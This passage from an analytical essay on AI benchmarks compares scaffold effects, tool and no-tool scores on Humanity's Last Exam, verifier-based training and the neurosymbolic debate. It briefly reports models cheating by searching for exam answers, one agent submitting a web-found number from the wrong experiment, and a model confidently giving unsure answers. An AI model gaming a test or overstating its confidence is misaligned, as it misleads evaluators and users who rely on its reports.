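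The results differ again on a corrected version of the benchmark. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20. They fixed or removed these and added new tasks, for a total of 39. The table gives the percentage solved.

| | CORE-Agent | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
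| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's 36-point advantage over CORE-Agent has shrunk to less than eight points, or three tasks. The comparison is still uneven, because the model had extended reasoning switched on in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent did better than Claude Code.

GPT-5.4 still gained 44 points by moving from CORE-Agent to Codex. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out why. The model got its answer by looking at an image of a chart in 56% of its attempts in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. In CORE-Agent, it often did this after failing to run the original code. In general, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the specific fault in a paper's code and 68% when they rewrote the code from scratch.

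A fault in the scaffold can make one model fail a task that another solves. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both attempted the same task in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 found no data because the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. It searched the web for the published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also met broken links, but it replaced them and solved the task.

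CORE-Bench shows that a badly matched scaffold can keep a model from doing most of what it is capable of. But it doesn't support Marcus's explanation, because CORE-Agent is also conventional software, and the only perfect score came from a model running in it.

*DeskCheck*, a scaffold for fixing bugs, is a better example of a design that improves results. According to *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), the model MiniMax-M3 solved 68% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Pro in DeskCheck and 53% in mini-SWE-agent. DeskCheck makes the model reason through what the code would do at each stage, for example which output a given input should produce. Removing only these reasoning steps lowered the score to 53% again. The scaffold added the 15 points by getting the network to reason more, rather than by reasoning with rules of its own.

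### Faulty connections and single runs

Other studies have reported gaps as large as the one on CORE-Bench. Liu and Han cite one study in which six scaffolds differed by 23.8 points on the same group of models, and another in which five scaffolds differed by 27.4 points on a single model.

Part of such a gap may come from how well the researchers connected each scaffold to the benchmark. In the study with five scaffolds, one scaffold, running the same model both times, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is twice the gap between the best and worst scaffolds in the study.

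Most comparisons run each combination only once, so chance can also distort the results. Ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as six points. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with three scaffolds in two runs. In the first run, on 445 tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that they would have reported as real if it had been their only run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

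Errors in published data can have a similar effect. Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% whose detailed file marked every task as unsolved. Keeping this file and one other faulty one would have made his estimate of how much particular pairings of model and software matter more than five times as large.

### Agents that cannot run code

These comparisons show that an elaborate scaffold usually adds little over a simple one. But every scaffold in them, even mini-SWE-agent, lets the model run programs, so Marcus could reply that code execution is the important symbolic part.

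Several experiments that restrict an agent's tools don't address this reply. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex either their normal tools, mainly a command line, or a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three points, but the agents could run code in every version. Yang and colleagues also note that in 2024, specialized tools for viewing and editing files raised an agent's score by 10.7 points over a plain command line. Specialized tools probably mattered more when models were weaker.

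In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the tests that agents write for themselves. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

Chen and colleagues then told two models that had written relatively few tests to write more, and two that had written many to stop writing them.

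| | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −1.8 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, though for Kimi the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 points. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens without new tests. The agents did not always follow the instruction, and they could still run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code. The experiment shows that writing extra test files adds little, but it does not measure how much the agents gained from running code in other ways.

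Lin and colleagues came much closer to removing execution. They gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 100 tasks each from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. In the restricted version, they told the agents not to run tests or project scripts and left out the software the projects need to run. The agents could still read and edit files and use a basic Python interpreter, for example to add two numbers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the two commercial agents solved.

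| | Project code blocked | No restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, Verified | 73 | 75 |

On average, the restriction lowered the success rate by 1.25 points. Of 400 pairs of attempts, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the restriction, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified tasks with the relevant commands disabled. It then solved 63%, compared with 67% without restrictions. A difference of four tasks in a hundred could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of several points.

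Liu and Han ran a similar test on harder tasks. They removed the command line from Claude Code, so Claude Opus 5 could read and edit files but not run anything. It solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks, compared with 35 or 36 when it could run code. Without the command line, the model wrote about 10,000 tokens of reasoning in a typical attempt, instead of 5,000 to 6,000. It may have been working out in writing what it would otherwise have found by running the code.

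Memorization could explain some of these results, because the bugs and their fixes are public and may have been in the training data. Lin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the fixes an agent wrote with and without execution. An agent reciting a remembered fix should usually write the same one both times. The two fixes were identical for 24% of the tasks in Claude Code and 1% in Codex, so word-for-word recall is an unlikely explanation for most of the successes. A model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently each time.

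A simpler reason is that many of the fixes are short. The commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of the tasks with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. They also found the right file more than 95% of the time when they could not run code.

The tests that agents chose to run were poor at catching mistakes, too. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' fixes that failed the official tests had passed the agents' own checks. An agent that misunderstands a bug report will probably write a test based on the same misunderstanding. If the code passes that test, it does what the agent intended, which may not be what the user wanted.

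Some evidence points the other way. In the runs that Dan and colleagues recorded, agents that tested their code after the last edit had about twice the odds of success, after allowing for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run. But nobody assigned the agents to test or not to test. An agent that is stuck may never finish a change to test, so the link could arise partly because agents that are already succeeding are more likely to test.

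Execution mattered far more for the logic circuits described earlier, which needed thousands of simple steps without a mistake. A strong model can often work out the effect of changing a few lines of code by reading the code. CORE-Bench differs from both because its questions are about the output of a paper's code. An agent that could not run the code could not honestly answer most of them, however well it could program.

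## How models perform when the tools are taken away

Coding agents that could not run code still fixed nearly as many bugs as agents that could, but that result covers only a few models at one moment. A comparison of successive models' unaided scores is needed to show whether the limits stayed the same while engineers built around them. An unaided model may answer at once or write pages of reasoning first. When developers publish a score "without tools", they have usually let the model reason first.

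In the long cited answers that Fan and colleagues collected, written reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average failure rate by only five points, and adding search lowered it by nearly 16 more. On a long puzzle, written reasoning can help more than search, because there is nothing to look up.

The first condition tests the network most directly, but developers publish the fewest scores for it. GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5 with everything switched off, which is some evidence that immediate answers improved as well. Most of the available results are for the second condition.

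### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The longest series of paired scores comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the exam appeared in January 2025 and covers more than 100 disciplines, from the classics to quantum chemistry. The organizers tested every question on leading models and removed those that a model got right, according to a University of Sydney article (2026). GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 8%.

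Those starting scores understate how much the models knew, because the organizers had selected questions that models failed. Any later model with somewhat different gaps would have gained a few points without being better overall, but the actual gains were too large to explain this way. By July 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* listed scores without tools of 20.3% for o3, 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4.

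The table lists the models whose scores are known both with and without tools. The Grok 4 figures come from *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, and the Claude Mythos Preview figures come from an online summary titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*. Figures for the other three models come from a comparison by the software company Vellum, which took them from Anthropic's announcement. The last column divides the tool gap by the percentage of questions the model got wrong without tools.

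| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap in points | Gap as a share of unaided failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

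The gap narrowed because the score without tools rose faster than the score with tools. Fable 5.1 without tools scores 22 points higher than Grok 4 with tools. This matches case A in the invented scores near the beginning, where the network does much of what the tools used to do.

The change looks smaller in the last column. Tools corrected about 18% of failures for both Grok 4 and Mythos Preview, so up to April 2026 the gap between scores with and without tools shrank only because the models failed fewer questions without them. The share corrected fell after that, but mostly in a single model. With 2,500 questions, chance alone can move each score by about a point, so the differences between Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5 mean little.

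Scores with tools can probably still rise somewhat, even if some of the exam's answers are wrong. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 70.0% in October 2026, five points above Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measured 55.5% for Fable 5 and 54.9% for Opus 5. Both results are about two points below the scores Anthropic reported for the models without tools, so they broadly support Anthropic's figures.

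### What a score without tools can hide

The label "no tools" rules out search engines and code interpreters, but not every workaround. In Google's table, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scores 34.8% without tools, 13.2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both scores appear in the same row under that label. But Deep Think uses parallel reasoning, which is a form of test-time search. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro happens to equal the full gain that Grok 4 got from tools.

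Some of Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain with tools may come from being able to reason for longer. In that condition, it could search the web and run code, but it could also work through up to 3 million tokens, with software compressing the conversation every 50,000.

Scores also depend on which questions are counted. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of Grok 4 in parallel, at 44.4%, while xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports 50.7% on only the questions without images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that other rankings often mix scores from the full exam and the text-only part, and that many leave out models with tools.

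Refusals became a problem in 2026. Fable 5 has safeguards that can decline questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it refused 9% of the exam in one independent run. A tester can count these refusals as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions instead. If the older model got half of them right, using it would add 4.5 points to the score, which is more than the difference between Fable 5.1's scores with and without tools.

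The most familiar worry is that a model with web access might find the answers during the test. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for signs of cheating. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a correction from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more cases. The detected cheating therefore barely affected that score, and any that went unnoticed would have inflated the score with tools and made the gap look wider than it was.

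Leakage into the training data has the opposite effect, because it raises the score without tools. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, about 16 months after the exam became public. A model that has read discussions of the questions needs a search engine less. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the narrowing this explains. Leakage probably doesn't explain most of it, since unaided models also improved greatly on newly generated planning tasks, which they could not have read about.

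Finally, developers change which tests they report. Google DeepMind now reports HLE-Diamond, on which Gemini 4 Neon scored 71.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%. These scores can't be added to the table above, because none of the models in it has a published score on both versions of the test.

Scaffolds can change a score even more than a new set of questions does. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, with 99.9%. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold that the test's organizers use for every company's models. Someone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's score in the standard scaffold would credit the network with 37 points that depended on OpenAI's software. Google DeepMind's table gives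 scores from two scaffolds for a software test called SWE-sweep. Gemini 4 Neon scored 39.0% in its developer's scaffold and 12.8% in mini-SWE-agent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored slightly lower in its developer's scaffold (8.3%) than in mini-SWE-agent (11.6%).

### Facts from memory

By contrast, scores from memory on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, hardly changed between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Nearly all of the gain came from search, so the gap between scores with and without search shows no sign of closing.

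OpenAI cut GPT-5 Thinking Mini's false answers mainly by getting it to decline more often. Anthropic's Opus 5, by contrast, must decline less often than Opus 4.8, because Anthropic reports that it is more accurate but also hallucinates slightly more. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis runs without web access, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and gives no points for declining to answer. A model with 70% right and 30% wrong scores 40, as does a model with 50% right, 10% wrong and 40% declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 40 in June, seven points above the previous best. That is a real improvement in reliability, but the score doesn't show whether the model had learned more or become more cautious. Opus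 4.8 also answered some of the questions in Fable 5's place.

The scoring rule is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended, with a threshold of one half. If developers start to compete on such tests, models will probably decline to answer more often.

### Long calculations and very easy questions

In calculation, the gap between models with and without tools has mostly shifted to longer problems. In 2024 Marcus could cite six-digit multiplication as a task that models failed but a pocket calculator could do. Raju and Netrapalli later found that reasoning models stay accurate up to some length, after which their accuracy drops steeply. The gap can therefore disappear at one length and remain as large as ever for slightly longer problems, so the length at which a model fails is the useful number to track.

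In the planning tests, GPT-4 needed a checker for small block problems, but the later o1-preview solved nearly all of them without one. On longer block problems, a checker still raised o1-preview's score by more than 70 points. Similarly, in the 2026 tests on logic circuits, code helped Sol 5.6 only with the deeper circuits.

Models can also be brittle on questions that need no long calculation, failing after a small change in wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, measured this directly with 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the models get no tools.

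The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each could solve every family of prompts at least once. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and across the versions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the difference between succeeding once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

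This partly supports Marcus's old complaint that models solve a riddle and then fail a variant of it. The best models of late 2026 still do that on roughly one in seven families of easy questions. The comparison is somewhat harsh on them, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got wrong. Failures to see a picture properly accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and further reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The remaining problem is mostly a weakness in vision, whereas Marcus's examples involved riddles and arithmetic.

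A tool would help with few of these failures. A user who has to write a program to count mugs has already counted them.

### How a verifier's work ends up in the network

Scores without tools rose for several reasons, including larger networks and better data. Another was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a training method that moves the benefit of an outside check into the network itself. It needs questions whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.

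1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with its reasoning.
2. A verifier marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that the reasoning in the right answers becomes more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely.
4. The procedure moves on to the next question and repeats this many thousands of times.

Some versions add a small reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer, or a penalty for changing the network too much from its starting state.

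Take the question 17 × 24, and a model with two habits. In 80% of its attempts it writes down a product straight away, and is right one time in ten. In the other 20% it splits the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adds them to get 408, and is right nine times in ten. Its overall success rate is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%

Out of eight attempts, about two are right. In a common method called GRPO, the procedure compares each attempt with the average of its group. The average reward here is 2/8, or 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO also divides by how widely the rewards vary, which changes the size of the step and not its direction.) About 70% of right attempts came from splitting, so splitting becomes more common. Suppose that after many questions the model splits 95% of the time. Its success rate is then

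0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 86%

The model has not improved at either method, but it chooses the better one more often. After training, users can get a right answer most of the time without the verifier, whereas before training they would have had to draw about seven attempts and check them to do equally well.

xAI describes how far a company can take this. For Grok 4 it ran reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 processors, with more than ten times the computing power of its earlier efforts, and extended the checkable questions from mathematics and programming to "many more domains". It also trained the model to use a code interpreter and a browser. Such training can raise both columns of the table at once, so a stable tool gap is compatible with rapid progress in the network.

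### New abilities or more frequent successes

In the multiplication example, training gave the model no new abilities. Whether that is true in general has been in dispute since April 2025, when Yue and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave pairs of models, one from before this kind of training and one from after, many attempts at the same mathematics problems. They then measured coverage, the share of problems a model answered correctly at least once.

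With one or a few attempts, the models trained with a verifier did clearly better than those without that training. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without it caught up and then passed them on multiple benchmarks. To isolate the effect of this training, Yue and colleagues used models that had learned to predict text and were then trained with a verifier, without training on worked solutions in between.

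The untrained models might catch up with the trained ones because rare successes accumulate over many attempts. They could overtake them because training makes some useful approaches rarer. Suppose that splitting fails on another problem and that only a third approach works, which the untrained model tries in 1% of its attempts. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding the answer. If training on other problems makes that approach a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to 3%. The trained model is better on most questions but has lost a few that it could once solve with luck. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, discussed below, lists several studies that found this loss of variety.

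One reply is that coverage overstates what untrained models can do, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still be counted as successful. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training rewards sound reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the final answer, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Luck may explain some of the untrained models' advantage, but probably not all of it, since most of the successful solutions that Brown and colleagues read were sound.

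*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) challenges this conclusion. It argues that training improves the single steps a model can already take, and that these then combine into new solutions. If a problem has 20 steps and the untrained model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves it about 12% of the time. Nobody samples a million attempts, so in any realistic comparison the ability is new, even though the untrained model could already take each step.

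The same paper cites experiments in which coverage did rise after training. These used artificial tasks such as Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Researchers can control which skills the model starts with in such tasks, unlike in competition problems. The artificial tasks are also simpler than most things people want models to do.

The opposing view has also gained support. The revised text of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from 2026 that this training activates more knowledge already in the network than it adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) notes that even before this training, models sometimes go back and check their own steps. It compares the rival explanations by intervening in a single base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes the contribution of training as "a few decisions the base model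 would not make". This resembles the multiplication example, where one early choice largely determines whether an attempt succeeds.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Training with verifiers creates very little that is new if the untrained model must show the ability less than once in a million attempts. If it is enough that nobody could have found the ability by checking a few hundred of the untrained model's attempts, the 20-step example shows that training can create a good deal, and the Countdown results suggest that it sometimes does.

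The distinction hardly matters to someone using a finished model, since a success rate that rises from 1% to 80% is an enormous gain either way, but it does affect how far the method can go. A model that never produces a right answer to a question gets no reward on it and learns nothing from it, so training has to start from problems the model can already solve some of the time. The method is also a poor way to teach facts. If a model has never read someone's birthday, the verifier can reward a lucky guess, but this doesn't help the model learn the other birthdays it hasn't read.

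## The dispute over what the workarounds show

When a model improves because a verifier graded its practice answers, one can credit either the network that learned or the software that graded them. Much of the argument over Marcus's predictions is about how to assign this kind of credit, and the two sides mostly agree on the benchmark scores.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

In July 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4, Marcus declared that his side had won in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025). Part of his argument is that deep learning now uses methods its leaders had rejected. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a G7 audience in 2018 that hybrids were like sticking electricity onto a gas engine instead of building an electric car. He said recent progress had not come "from people putting programs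 inside". In 2023 OpenAI began to let its models run Python, which Marcus regards as literally putting programs inside.

Marcus's main evidence was xAI's chart of scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores without tools seemed to level off as computing power grew, and scores with tools were clearly higher. He concluded that scaling was reaching diminishing returns and that many recent improvements probably came from better use of symbolic tools. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November 2024 that several models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling".

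Marcus was right that tools helped, and Hinton's remark was poor advice for anyone building a product. But the leveling off did not last. Fourteen months later, Claude Fable 5.1 without tools scored 22 points higher than Grok 4 had with tools.

Marcus also wrote in the essay that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on complex tasks that require reasoning. By April 2026, he was calling Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model and saying it was better because it was neurosymbolic. But the agents of 2025 could run code too, so they were neurosymbolic by the same definition. Something else must have improved, and the scaffold tests described earlier suggest it was mainly the model.

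Marcus claims vindication for only part of his program. He wrote in 2025 that adding a code interpreter to a language model has value, but that AI needs much closer integration and that keeping language models at the core may be a mistake. In 2026 he described hybrids as the first of four steps he had laid out in 2020, with three still to come.

### A case that does not need a stall

Belle and Marcus argue more carefully that hybrid AI can to a large extent "remain agnostic" about how deep learning develops, partly because networks don't provide guarantees. A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, some of which may break a rule. Better training can make violations rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. A network that recommends drug doses, for instance, might on rare occasions exceed the legal maximum, a limit that one line of ordinary code can always enforce.

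They also argue that logical reasoning should still work when names change. Because language models often fail on small variations, they consider a separate logical solver "unavoidable". This argument has since weakened. When researchers replaced the names in 360 planning tasks with random strings, the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231.

Belle and Marcus concede that hybrids can fail too, because a network may still break a rule that developers built into the measure it was trained to improve. They still find it hard to imagine a rigorous alternative for anyone who rejects the idea that "scaling is all you need". Their argument leaves out longer written reasoning and training with verifiers, which improved networks without simply making them larger. One could also call those methods hybrids, but then the dispute is about what counts as a hybrid.

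### Whether the definition has become too wide

Critics made that complaint as soon as the 2025 essay appeared. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter called the essay a surrender. If a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the commenter wrote, then the major AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another said Marcus had always called language models the wrong approach and was now retreating to a much weaker claim. Other readers replied by quoting his writing from 2001, 2018 and 2022, and the second commenter withdrew the accusation.

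The quotations did answer that charge, because Marcus had called for hybrids all along and had counted AlphaGo and Google Search among them well before ChatGPT existed. Others also use "neurosymbolic" broadly. Marcus quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. A slide from a UNC Charlotte course is titled "LLMs with Tools are Neuro-Symbolic" and includes retrieval systems in its list of tools.

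But an old definition can still be too broad to support a claim of vindication. In the 2025 essay, Marcus also says a system borrows from symbolic AI when it draws several answers and combines them, or when its developer trains a network on data that symbolic rules produced. By that definition, nearly every leading model is partly symbolic even with its tools switched off. No result could then count against the claim that hybrids were necessary, because a model's success would support hybrids and its failure could be blamed on too few symbols.

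In *Neurosymbolic AI*, the London computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) uses a stricter definition. He describes a cycle in which software translates rules into a network, the network learns from data, and another procedure extracts improved rules from the network. For example, a network might learn from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. If the procedure extracts the general rule that anything exceeding the larger of two things also exceeds the smaller, that rule holds however many towers there are, and it holds for numbers too.

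D'Avila Garcez thinks a language model isn't neurosymbolic just because it reads and writes symbols, or because its programmers used Python, though he does accept an agent that writes and runs code as neurosymbolic. In December 2025 he wrote that the leaders of the AI industry had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as a mainstream approach. Five months earlier, Marcus had announced that the approach had been vindicated in the industry. Both men support hybrids and were looking at much the same products, but d'Avila Garcez wanted repeated exchange between rules and networks, which a chatbot with a Python interpreter does not provide.

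### Kautz's classification

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposed the best-known classification of hybrids in a 2020 lecture. It sorts them by how they combine neural and symbolic parts. The last column applies his classification to examples from earlier sections.

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A language model alone |
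| A symbolic problem solver calls a network | AlphaProof, whose search program gets suggestions from a network |
| A network turns its input into symbols, and a reasoning program takes over | A fixed pipeline in which a model writes a program and an interpreter computes the answer |
| Symbolic rules shape the network's training | A model that learns from proofs Lean has accepted |
| Rules become templates for the structure of the network | None of the systems discussed earlier |
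| A network calls a symbolic reasoning engine when it needs one | A chatbot that decides to run Python |

*Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of the field, puts GPT-3 in the first row of Kautz's table. GPT-2 would belong in the same row, yet Marcus calls it a "pure LLM" that made no direct use of symbols, and he used it to show what such models could not do. A system's place in the table is therefore not enough to vindicate hybrids.

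Web search is hard to classify. A model that decides when to search seems to fit the last row, where, according to *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024), the symbolic part assists if the network invokes it. But a search engine finds text without reasoning about it, and in the original retrieval system of Lewis and colleagues, neural networks did both the searching and the writing. That system fits better in the first row, as a language model given extra text to read.

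Claude Code belongs in two rows. Its model determines when to run a program, as in the last row, while a conventional program with many fixed rules determines when to call the model, as in the second. Marcus stressed the conventional program. AlphaProof also fits two rows, because it used Lean during both training and the search. These overlaps are one reason to treat the table as a description of how a system's parts are connected. It doesn't measure how much each part contributes. The field has also not agreed on a single classification, according to *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026).

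Kautz counts tool use as neurosymbolic. His University of Virginia project page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes its aim as enabling language models to use formal reasoning tools. His 2024 essay *Tools Are All You Need*, in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), goes further than Marcus has. Kautz says he means the title literally, and that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true artificial intelligence. He grants that one could build a theorem prover out of a neural network, but calls the idea "computationally perverse" when good theorem provers already exist.

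He illustrated this with a puzzle about three houses in a row, A, B and C. Alice owns the house with the cat, the dog's house is not next to the cat's, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. The third owner is Bob, and the third pet is a bird. GPT-4 put the cat in the middle house, which leaves nowhere for the dog. Kautz then told the model how to call a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a list of logical conditions true. GPT-4 translated the puzzle correctly for the solver, which put Alice and the cat in A, Charles and the bird in B, and Bob and the dog in C.

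That answer meets every condition, but so does the one in which Bob and Charles change places. The solver stops when it finds one solution, and GPT-4 presented that solution as the answer. Finding the other would have required a second query. Kautz also had to explain how to handle other kinds of problem. For example, GPT-4 did not correctly test whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions until he told it to add the opposite of the conclusion and check that no solution remains.

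Two prominent advocates of hybrids disagree about the main point, which is whether the add-on is enough. Kautz thinks it is, while Marcus thinks it is a beginning.

### What the bitter lesson excludes

Richard Sutton argued against hand-built knowledge in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In his view, "search and learning" were the methods that won as computing power grew, and he told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still applied.

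Sutton lists search among the methods that have won out, but Marcus counts it as a classic symbolic technique, so both can cite AlphaGo, which learned to judge positions and searched through possible moves. The chess program Stockfish, which Scientific American gives as an example of a successful hybrid, can also support either view. It pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. The network replaced human-written rules for judging positions, which Sutton can cite as evidence, but the developers kept the search, which Marcus can cite.

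Symbolic components differ in whether people would have to rewrite them for a different task. AlphaGeometry's geometric rules and the block-stacking robot's planning rules would need rewriting. A Python interpreter or a command line works for both tax returns and protein data, and the model has learned how to use it. Lean's proof-checking kernel is similarly general, at least within mathematics. Mathlib is in between, because volunteers wrote its theorems by hand but a model can apply them to problems nobody had in mind.

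Sutton's lesson is a warning against components that have to be rewritten for each task, and it hardly applies to a general tool like Python. In his texts from 2018 to 2022, Marcus asked for both kinds of component. His description of deep learning as one tool among many fits a chatbot with a code interpreter quite well. His 2020 program of stored knowledge and explicit models of the world goes much further, and leading products have not adopted it as their core.

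The 2018 paper also proposed that networks handle "perceptual classification" and symbolic systems handle "inference and abstraction". In coding agents, the network reads the bug report, infers what is probably wrong and selects what to try, while the interpreter carries out instructions. These agents include a symbolic system, as Marcus wanted, but the network does much of the inference that he expected symbolic systems to do.

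Hybrids built for a particular task are still useful, especially where data are scarce. The computer scientist Jiayuan Mao used a network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told *Nature* that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, her system still reaches 92%. A result like this doesn't contradict Sutton's argument, because he is describing which methods do best as computing power grows over decades.

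Leslie Kaelbling, the MIT roboticist who supervised Mao, considers the contest a distraction. "I'm a magpie", she said, and she will use anything that makes her robots better. She is not especially committed to symbols, and called the Cyc project's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Her approach makes sense for building robots, but it is less help to an investor or forecaster who has to guess whether the next large gain will come from a bigger network or from better software around it.

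### Two forecasts that sound alike

The prediction that AI progress would stall was wrong. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad and gold-medal standard in 2025, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These results leave partly open whether deep learning alone would stall, which is a different claim but easy to confuse with the first.

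The forecast about deep learning alone is harder to score, because it isn't clear what "alone" means. A tester can switch off a model's tools, but cannot remove what the network learned when a program graded its answers during training. A clean test would require training a leading model without such grading. Companies have little reason to do this, because it would be very expensive and would probably produce a worse product.

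Scores without tools show that networks that had help in training kept improving when they worked without it. The best unaided score in the paired results for Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25.4% to 60.9% between July 2025 and September 2026.

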